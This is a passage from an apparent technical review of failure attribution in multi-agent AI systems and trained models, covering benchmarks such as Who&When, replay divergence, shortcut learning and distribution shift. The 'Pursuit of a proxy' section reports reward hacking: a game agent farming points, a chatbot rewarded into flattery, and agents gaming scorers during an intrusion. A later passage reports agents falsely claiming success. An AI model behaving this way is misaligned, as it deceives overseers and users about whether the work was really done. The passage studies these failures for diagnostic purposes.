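Deng and colleagues' own method first maps which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent left the film *Demon Slayer* out of a comparison at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The table was correct, so the method identified step 16 as the cause, as the annotators had. It found the exact step in 49–53% of all runs.

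This advantage largely disappears if answers only need to be close to the right step. When answers within three steps either way counted as correct, reading the whole log succeeded in 61–73% of runs and the new method in 69–72%. That test is lenient, since the window covers most of a nine-step run. But allowing an error of just one step was enough to raise the whole-log method's accuracy to about 46%. Many of its answers were therefore one step off, and some of these errors may come from misnumbering the steps rather than misdiagnosing the failure.

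### Training a model to find the fault

AgenTracer addresses the shortage of labelled examples by creating them from runs of six multi-agent systems. For each failed run, Zhang and colleagues corrected one step at a time, starting from the beginning, until a rerun succeeded. In successful runs, they corrupted a randomly chosen step and kept the result if the run then failed. This gave them more than 2,000 failures in which they knew the step responsible. They used these to train a small model with eight billion weights. Half of the training reward was for naming the right agent and half for naming a step at or near the right one. A guess one step away earned 61% of the step reward, and a guess two steps away earned 14%.

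The causal methods of 2026 use larger models without further training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, have a model list small deviations and draw an arrow from one step to another only if it judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about. The program then follows the arrows in both directions and estimates how much each correction would have improved the answer. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also represents a run as a graph of influences. The following table gives the share of steps that each method identified exactly in Who&When:

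| Method and model | Told the correct answer? | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log, Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer | No | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| DCFA, DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 53.2% | 22.4% |
| Whole log, Claude Opus 5 | No | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Influence graphs, Claude Opus 5 | No | 55.2% | 29.3% |

"The correct answer" here means the answer to the agents' task, not the location of the error. Zhang and colleagues found that knowing this answer sometimes made models less accurate at locating the error, even though it should help.

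Only 58 of the runs are long, so the percentages in the last column can mislead. AgenTracer beat Claude Sonnet 4 by one run, 12 to 11, and with Opus 5 the influence graphs found 17 against 13. AgenTracer is still impressive for its size, since much larger models did worse, but the table doesn't show that it locates steps better than the best general model of its time.

Comparisons between studies are even less certain. On the short runs, DeepSeek-R1 reading the whole log found about 30% of the steps in Zhang's tests but 16.7% in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so details such as the prompt can matter as much as the choice of method. Comparisons within one study that use the same model are better evidence. In Wang's study, the causal method beat the strongest of five others by an average of 12.5 percentage points on short runs and 4.0 on long ones. But it is slow, taking about 300 seconds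 per run compared with 15 for reading the whole log. Most of that time is spent on the final refinement, which added less than three points.

A developer may care less about whether a diagnosis names the exact step than about whether it helps repair the system. Zhang and colleagues gave AgenTracer's explanations to three agent systems before another attempt and report gains of 4.8–14.2%. CRITIC, an older method of self-criticism, made one of the systems worse. Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses to improve written instructions for later tasks, and accuracy rose by 6–15 points. An explanation can help without naming the right step, so these gains don't confirm the attribution scores.

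The layout-aware approach in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into MAST's 14 modes without naming an agent or a step. A program works out how the agents are connected, for example in a chain or around a central coordinator, and gives the diagnosing model information about which failures are common in that layout. On 851 runs from the MAST collection, providing the true layout raised a small model's macro-F1, which weights all 14 modes equally, from 0.173 to 0.350. Providing the layout inferred by the program raised it to 0.346. A larger model without this help scored 0.372, so the main benefit is that a cheaper model becomes almost as good.

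Part of the gain may come from using the frequency of each label rather than from analyzing the run. The common failures came from an earlier release of the same collection, in which a language model had assigned most of the labels. However, the gains were similar on runs with injected faults, and the method kept 82% of its usual score when the researchers held back one framework at a time.

### Injected errors are easier to find

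Human annotators don't normally rerun a system to check that their correction would have made the run succeed. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this problem by creating the failures itself. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and inserts an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), the run is included only if it then fails. The collection has 12,326 failures from 15 agent frameworks, sorted into 18 kinds of error, and includes tasks with images and video.

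Scores on it are much higher. Deng and colleagues tested the same methods and models on 300 of its text runs:

| Exact step identified | Who&When | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 15–18% | 68–72% |
| Halving | 32–38% | 64–70% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 76–80% |

Both columns cover the same models, so better models can't explain the difference. A likely explanation is that an injected error interrupts a run that was otherwise going well, whereas a natural failure often contains several weak steps and no obvious break. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out single-agent runs because attribution methods already score close to the maximum on them. A program may also detect traces of the injection instead of finding the error itself. *BLADE* (2026) removed background data from the files because it revealed where the errors had been inserted.

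Identifying the kind of error remains difficult even in this collection, so a developer may learn where the error occurred but not what it was. When the models read the whole log, they chose the right one of the 18 kinds in 26–28% of runs. Deng's method did so in 34–41%.

A high score on injected errors is good evidence that a method can detect one clear mistake in an otherwise sound run. The lower scores on natural runs are a better guide to performance on ordinary failures, even though the labels for those runs are less certain.

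### More than one right answer

In the depot's example, any of three corrections would have made the run succeed. Choosing the earliest gives a single answer, but not always the most useful one. If search agents often confuse similar numbers, the depot might benefit more from a checker that compares the numbers than from further work on the search. A method that named step 3 would then score zero even though its advice was good.

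Tanjim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that a failure often has more than one responsible step and that competent analysts can reasonably disagree. Their benchmark therefore records several views of the same failure, and the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists the benchmark's labels as covering more than one step. Some runs in Who&When Pro also have several accepted answers, and a method gets full credit for matching any of them.

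People can agree closely on which step of a failed run was critical. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each of 486 failed runs. Agreement was very high (Fleiss' kappa 0.91) on the 400 customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps. On the 86 software-repair runs, which averaged 120 steps, kappa was 0.67, and in about 8% of these runs all three people chose different steps. Defining the cause as a single step seems workable for short, orderly tasks and less so for long technical ones.

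If no single correction would make the run succeed, C is empty and the run has no decisive error. Wang and colleagues then choose the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one Who&When run, the agents had to find a character missing from a short program. The answer was a backtick, but they gave the letter "k". At step 8, an agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language, and at step 9 the coordinator passed them on unchecked. At step 12, a third agent made up a solution based on them. According to the analysis, correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped without fully solving the problem, so the method selected step 12.

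The new rule always gives an answer, but the answer means something different. The method also has a language model predict the result of each correction instead of running the agents again. If the model wrongly predicts what the agents would have done, the estimate will be wrong even when the reasoning about it is careful.

### When a replay goes differently

Rerunning the agents is more convincing, but agents vary from run to run, so a corrected run may succeed by luck. AgenTracer's procedure stops at the first correction followed by success, so it can stop too early. If the true error is at step 6 and each rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding for unrelated reasons, the search will stop at one of the first five steps 41% of the time. Chance also affects tests with injected faults, since an agent may fail by chance after a harmless change.

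A fairer test needs repeated runs with and without the correction, all starting from the same point:

effect of step t = P(success with t corrected) − P(success with t unchanged)

Success in 16 of 20 corrected runs at the depot is weak evidence for the correction if 14 of 20 unchanged runs also succeed, because the original failure was then mostly due to chance.

An agent run restarted from a saved state can diverge from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 intermediate states of an agent benchmark and checked that the copies were identical. They replaced the language model with a fixed program so that only the environment could vary, and the tools failed at random in 5% or 20% of calls. After the states were restored, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases at the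 5% failure rate and in 20 of 24 at the 20% rate.

The copies had omitted the computer's current position in its sequence of random numbers. Each restored run began the sequence again, so different tool calls failed than in the original run. Five restored copies agreed with one another every time, so comparing them with each other would never have revealed the problem. Once the researchers also saved the position, all the differences disappeared.

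The final score was the same in every case because the fixed program could retry failed calls. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test whether a language model would also have recovered, so the experiment shows that a replay can differ from the original run, but it doesn't show that published attributions are wrong. They recommend that researchers measure how often an unedited replay matches the original before interpreting an edited one.

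Several newer methods continue an agent's run after changing a step. DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved point, and Causal Agent Replay repeats the continuation to estimate a range of outcomes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no published measurement of replay accuracy for either method, and researchers have validated Causal Agent Replay only on two artificial models. Exact replay may not be possible when the model runs on a provider's servers. When ByteDance looks for a defective chip, it can repeat a training job exactly because it controls the whole cluster. Without that control, researchers have to rely on repeated runs and accept some uncertainty about the cause.

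### Repairing one component at a time

Testing a cause by correcting it is older than language-model agents. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to a system that captioned photographs. One learned component suggested words for what was in the picture, another wrote candidate sentences, and a third ranked them. The researchers paid people online to correct one component's output, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and had people judge the final captions.

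Such an experiment estimates how much a better component would help before anybody builds it. It also showed that better parts can leave the whole no better. Suppose 40 of 100 captions are bad:

| Components at fault | Bad captions |
|---|---|
| Word detector only | 10 |
| Ranker only | 10 |
| Both | 20 |

Repairing either component alone fixes a different ten captions, while repairing both fixes all 40. The remaining 20 need both repairs, so their failures can't be attributed to just one component. Repairing a component can even make the output worse if a later component has learned to compensate for its mistakes.

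The method suits systems whose intermediate results people can understand and correct. For example, a person can remove "dog" from a list of words describing a picture of a cat, but can't correct the thousands of numbers that parts of a neural network pass to each other. People's corrections may also be better than any component engineers could build, so the measured gain is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

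### Causes inside one trained model

A single model has no messages to inspect, so developers look for the cause in the training program, the inputs the model fails on, or the training data.

Bug locators examine the training program. Some check its code against known rules, and others monitor signals such as the loss while the model trains. DeepFD, which monitors signals, compares them with those from programs with known faults and suggests the likely kind of fault. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared several such tools on real and artificial faults. The best tool found on average 31% of the faults in a program when only the developer's own correction counted as right. DeepFD averaged 61% when the researchers also accepted other corrections that worked equally well.

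The second figure is fairer for someone who only wants a working model, because a network that learns too slowly might recover with either a higher learning rate or a different training method. But more than half of DeepFD's suggestions were still wrong, so a developer would have to try each one.

Other tools look for groups of inputs with unusually high error. They typically represent each input as a list of numbers, so that similar inputs are close together, and search for clusters where the model is often wrong. At the depot, a good tool would put the barred sevens in one group. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested its method on 1,235 already known groups, and the method correctly identified 36% of them.

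A long search will also turn up groups that have high error rates only by chance. If a model gets 5% of inputs wrong, a random group of 20 has a 1.6% chance of containing at least four errors. A tool that examined a thousand separate groups like this would find about 16 with an error rate of 20% or more, even if the errors were random. The developer should therefore test a suspicious group on new inputs.

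Someone also has to recognise what the images in a group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled study in which 15 people looked at 40 groups of images and tried to work out where an object detector failed. Groups from two discovery tools helped somewhat more than those from a simple baseline, but people still had trouble forming the right hypothesis. The study was small, but it measured an important step that automatic scores leave out.

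The ideal way to trace an output to a training example is to remove the example, retrain the model and measure how the output changes. Doing this for millions of examples would take too much computation, so practical methods estimate the change, often from gradients. *DATE-LM* (2025) compared such methods on language models in three tasks: choosing useful training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and finding the source of a factual statement. No method was best at all three, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers set up each task.

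Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing each example could fail to reveal the depot's fault. Removing any one of the mislabelled sevens would change almost nothing, because the model would learn the same mistake from the hundreds of others. The depot would have to correct the whole group and retrain the model, but first it would need to discover that barred sevens were the problem.

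## Failures that recur across domains

Correcting the depot's barred sevens doesn't help a hospital or a bank. But some failures seem to arise in much the same way in fields that have little else in common. Developers in a new field could look for these failures in advance, and a remedy from one field might work in another.

### A test for recurrence

A failure recurs across domains if independent groups have found the same mechanism, defined in the same way, in at least two fields of use. The mechanism is how a fault leads to a failure. Failures with different mechanisms usually need different repairs, even if they look the same from outside.

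Failures in different domains can share a name but need different fixes. In research on training, "underspecification" means that good test scores don't determine how a model will behave on new kinds of input. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) uses the word to mean that a programmer has described a task vaguely. A clearer description would solve this problem but not the one in training. In the paper, vague descriptions made coding models' answers 2.79 times as inconsistent on average, but on many tasks the models still settled on a single interpretation, so their answers gave no sign that the description was unclear.

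"Missing verification" is just as ambiguous. In one of the MAST traces, a reviewing agent approved a chess program because it compiled. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined agents that carry out scientific research. Its most frequent failure pattern, found in 660 of 800 analyses, was "uncorrected self-awareness", in which the agent identifies a problem but doesn't correct it. A more thorough check would help with the chess program but not with an agent that has already identified the problem.

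*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) describes a way to test experimentally whether failures share a mechanism. When an agent fails, a language model proposes the condition that triggered the error. The program then builds new tasks that keep this condition but change the domain, data or output format. For example, if an agent analyses data but never saves the required report, a new task might require it to query a database and save the result in another format. Trying to save the file and failing would not count as the same error, although the file is missing either way. If at least three new tasks are run and the error recurs in two-thirds or more of them, ProbeAgent attributes it to the agent's general behaviour. If the error never recurs, the original task was probably responsible.

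This procedure tests two parts of the definition, the shared mechanism and the change of domain. It doesn't provide independent confirmation, because one team's software builds the tasks and a language model judges whether the error is the same.

### Distribution shift

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten data sets in which the training data differ from the test data in realistic ways. They trained a standard model on each and compared its performance on familiar and new data. Four of the results were:

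| Task | What changed | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | The hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | The year | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Recognising toxic comments | The demographic group mentioned | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Completing computer code | The software project | 75.4% | 67.9% |

The land-use figures are for the region where the model did worst. For toxic comments, the first figure is an average over all comments and the second is for the group where the model did worst.

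Performance fell on all ten WILDS data sets. To check whether the new data were simply harder, the researchers also trained a model partly on data like those in the test for four of the data sets, including land use. That model did much better on the same kind of test, which rules out difficulty as the main explanation. Because Koh and colleagues chose data sets on which performance dropped, WILDS shows that distribution shift can cause failures in many fields, but not how often it does. They also describe five other data sets on which the shift did little harm, including one on recognising objects in driving scenes from different places.

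A well-known medical case is harder to interpret. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than its developer had reported. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

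Differences between hospitals and in how sepsis was defined may each explain part of the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in other outside tests. These figures aren't enough to tell how much of that variation came from differences in patients, hospital routines or definitions.

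Distribution shift is difficult to study in current large models because outsiders rarely know what would be new to a model trained on much of the internet. Researchers can still vary how they present a question. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which small formatting changes that kept the meaning the same changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That maximum isn't typical, and it doesn't show how much the newest models' performance drops when they move to a new hospital or company.

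### Shortcut learning

A model can score well by relying on a clue unrelated to its intended task. Suppose a depot uses a model to read postcodes from photographs of parcels on two conveyor belts, and the grey belt carries mostly local parcels, whose postcodes start with 2. The model could guess the first digit from the colour of the belt, and the depot might not notice until it replaced the belt.

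*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of shortcut learning, and suggests that shortcuts may be common to all learning systems, including biological ones. The paper is a review and a proposal, so evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from experiments in particular fields.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Anyone who knew which hospital an image came from could therefore guess fairly well whether it showed pneumonia without looking at the lungs. Ranking the Mount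 Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

A network could identify the hospital from the image in more than 99.9% of cases at both places. The researchers trained a pneumonia model on images from both and tested it on several sets:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model did much better on the combined images than on images from either hospital alone. This would be expected if it used the hospital as a shortcut, because identifying the hospital helps only when the test includes images from both.

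Zech and colleagues then varied the suspected cause by selecting 10,000 patients from each hospital and controlling how many had pneumonia. When both groups had the same rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on the combined test. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score on the combined test rose, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the difference in rates inflated the score. The size of the loss in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

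Shortcut learning meets the test for recurrence because other groups have found it in different kinds of data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, and language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by how many words the two share. In each case, a clue that predicted the label in the training data no longer predicted it elsewhere.

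Shortcuts are also still a concern with models that combine images and text. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that scores on medical benchmarks overstate how well these models interpret images, because the models may rely on clues in the wording of the question. Such a model could answer a question about an X-ray correctly without using the X-ray. This resembles the hospital shortcut, except that the misleading clue is in the text.

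### Underspecification

Whether a model learns a shortcut can depend on chance. One training run at the depot might produce a model that uses the colour of the belt, while another produces one that reads the digit. If both get 99.5% of postcodes right, the depot has no reason, from the test alone, to prefer either. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good test scores, and show that these models can behave very differently in use.

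In their experiments, they train the same model several times, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. They then compare how much the models differ on the standard test and on "stress tests" with harder or more unusual inputs.

In an image experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 classifier. The copies averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's standard score was almost no help in predicting how well it would do on the pixelated images compared with the other copies.

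Ten copies of a model trained to detect diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. The smaller number of images from that camera type didn't easily explain the difference. Ten copies of a skin-condition model also varied in accuracy within particular skin types, but chance could explain the variation for most types.

For language, the researchers pre-trained five copies of BERT, a model from 2018, and fine-tuned each 20 times. Each of the 100 models matched pronouns to the right person in 96.0–96.5% of ordinary cases. But the correlation between a model's choices and the actual share of women in different occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others with almost the same accuracy.

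Several groups besides D'Amour's had already found this kind of instability in language models. WILDS is a partial counterexample. Excluding two data sets that measure performance on small groups, Koh and colleagues found that the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 percentage points on new data and 2.0 on familiar data. They suggest that training on several domains and choosing models by their performance on shifted data may have reduced the problem. Underspecification recurs across fields, but how much it matters depends on the training data and the tests.

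Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much copies of a language model trained with different random seeds disagree about the next token during training. Larger models became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Scale may therefore reduce underspecification, but the models converged less reliably on rare words than on common ones, and an average over all tokens can hide disagreements on unusual inputs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that changing the seed still caused significant variation in overall scores and individual predictions, so a developer who fine-tunes a large model can't assume that a second run would give the same answers.

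### Pursuit of a proxy

Designers often can't measure what they want from a system, so they train or score it on a substitute. The system may then improve its score on the substitute without achieving the goal, a failure that Microsoft's 2019 list calls reward hacking.

In an early example from 2016, OpenAI described a reinforcement learning agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and these points served as a proxy for the goal of winning the race. The agent learned to circle and hit the same few targets because this earned more points than finishing the race.

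The GPT-4o update of April 2025 probably involved the same mechanism in a chatbot, since users' thumbs-up ratings rewarded flattery as well as useful answers. In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score without solving them. The boat and the chatbot learned their behaviour from a reward during training, whereas the agents in the intrusion worked out how to satisfy the scorer during the task. In both kinds of failure, the score did not match the goal, but changing the training reward would not remove a loophole from a scorer already in use.

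The mechanism thus appears in games, conversation and cybersecurity. The evidence is less independent than it is for shortcut learning, because all three cases involve OpenAI's systems and OpenAI is the main source for two of them. METR's investigation of the intrusion is the best independent support. These cases also don't show how often current agents pursue a proxy in ordinary work, especially since the agents in the intrusion had unusually strong reasons to look for a loophole.

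The billing codes in the sepsis case may be another proxy. A model that predicts them well could be identifying patients the hospital will bill for sepsis, rather than those who need treatment now. Nobody has shown that this caused the poor results in Michigan.

### Where each failure has appeared

The following table adds four other common descriptions of failure and gives the kind of evidence from each field:

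| | Medicine | Images and vehicles | Text and conversation | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Tests at new hospitals | Tests on new satellite images | Tests on comments about different groups | – |
| Shortcut learning | Experiments with X-rays | Review of earlier research | Stress tests | – |
| Underspecification | Repeated training | Repeated training | Repeated training | – |
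| Pursuit of a proxy | – | – | Developer's post-mortem | Game experiment, outside investigation |
| Missing verification | – | – | – | Annotated logs |
| Silent failure | Patients the sepsis model missed | – | – | Incident records, fault injection |
| Lost or stale context | – | Crash investigation | – | Annotated logs, fault injection |
| Human over-reliance | – | Crash investigation | Court records | – |

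A dash doesn't mean that the failure never occurs in that field, or that nobody has looked for it.

The evidence for the upper rows comes mostly from experiments with trained models, and for the lower rows mostly from logs and investigations of whole systems. This difference partly reflects what each method can detect. Someone who retrains a classifier 50 times can detect underspecification but not an operator's inattention, while the reverse is true for a crash investigator.

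Silent failure is widespread, but the term describes how a failure looks, not how it arises. A missed case of sepsis and an incomplete message between agents have little in common except that neither raises an alarm. False claims of success are a narrower category. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found them in 27.4% of runs without any added hazards, averaged over 16 models, and in 61.4% of runs that combined several hazards. One hazard, concerning the agent's authority, alone raised the share to 59.3%, so combining hazards added little.

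"Lost context" also covers different mechanisms. A programmed rule made Uber's test car discard the pedestrian's earlier positions, while an agent may lose its conversation history or rely on an old database record. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) reports another problem, "context pollution", in which irrelevant data leads an agent to a wrong conclusion. Keeping more information would help the car but could make context pollution worse.

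Human over-reliance is a stronger candidate for a shared mechanism. The operator of Uber's self-driving car was supposed to watch the road, and lawyers are supposed to check citations before filing them, but in both cases a person failed to provide the safeguard the system needed. The crash investigation had much better evidence of what the operator was doing than court records usually have about lawyers, and those records rarely show whether lawyers failed to check citations because they trusted the software.

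### Are most failures local?

The opposing view is that failures depend mainly on the details of one system, so general categories are of little help. AdaMAST's results support this view, since its detailed failure lists for six domains had little in common. ProbeAgent's results also fit, since it generated 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures in 22 combinations of model and agent software, an average of no more than 2.3 failures each. The number of descriptions depends partly on how similar the researchers required failures in a group to be, because a stricter setting can split broad groups into smaller ones.

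*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of agents, analysed 6,028 failed runs on 45 benchmarks from three models, each run in two kinds of agent software. Wrong facts, faulty algorithms and changes that broke hidden tests were the main failures for every model in both kinds of software. These categories mostly describe the error rather than its cause. A wrong fact, for example, could come from a poor search, an outdated source or a reasoning mistake. The labels are also uncertain. Agreement between two human annotators had a kappa of 0.66, and the language model that labelled most of the runs reached only 0.51 against the agreed human labels.

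Some apparent failures in comparisons across domains are caused by faulty tests. Human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. In one software task, the test required particular labels and log messages that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution would fail. If many benchmarks share this kind of defect, an agent may wrongly appear to have a general weakness.

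*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) found that each model's mix of failures varied by less than two or three percentage points across three agent frameworks, which suggests that those failures came more from the model than from the software around it. In the message-loss experiments, however, changing how agents were connected rescued far more runs than changing the model. These results are compatible because the frameworks may have given the model much the same information, while the connections between agents determined whether vital evidence arrived at all.

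Much of the disagreement is about the level of detail. AdaMAST's lists overlapped much more at the level of broad families. These families can help a developer decide where to look, but they may combine failures that need different repairs.

### Do fixes carry over?

Koh and colleagues tested three training methods meant to make models more robust to distribution shift, and none worked across fields. One of them, Group DRO, concentrates on whichever group the model handles worst. On toxic comments, it raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 56.0% to 70.0%, still well below the overall average of 92.2%. On most of the other data sets, all three methods made little difference or did harm. IRM, which looks for patterns that hold in every training domain, reduced accuracy on a set of cell images from 29.9% to 8.2%.

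These results are from 2020, and most of the methods had been designed for other settings. A newer case from medicine is more encouraging, although the remedy is designed to be local. Hospitals can adjust the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems that had all made the adjustment. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version.

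The study can't show how much of the improvement came from local adjustment, because Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier problems with its method, and all four health systems adjusted the new version before using it. The systems still needed very different alert thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases, with Michigan at 14 out of 100 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. At those thresholds, only 13–26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

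The evidence on agents is mixed too. MAST's general checklist worked almost as well on software bugs as one tailored to them. However, clear roles helped the simulated software company but not the debates.

Tests have transferred between domains more easily than repairs. WILDS compared how models performed on familiar and new data for tissue images, satellite photographs and computer code. D'Amour's team tested models for eye scans, photographs and text by training them repeatedly. A developer in another field could use both tests without knowing in advance which repair would work.
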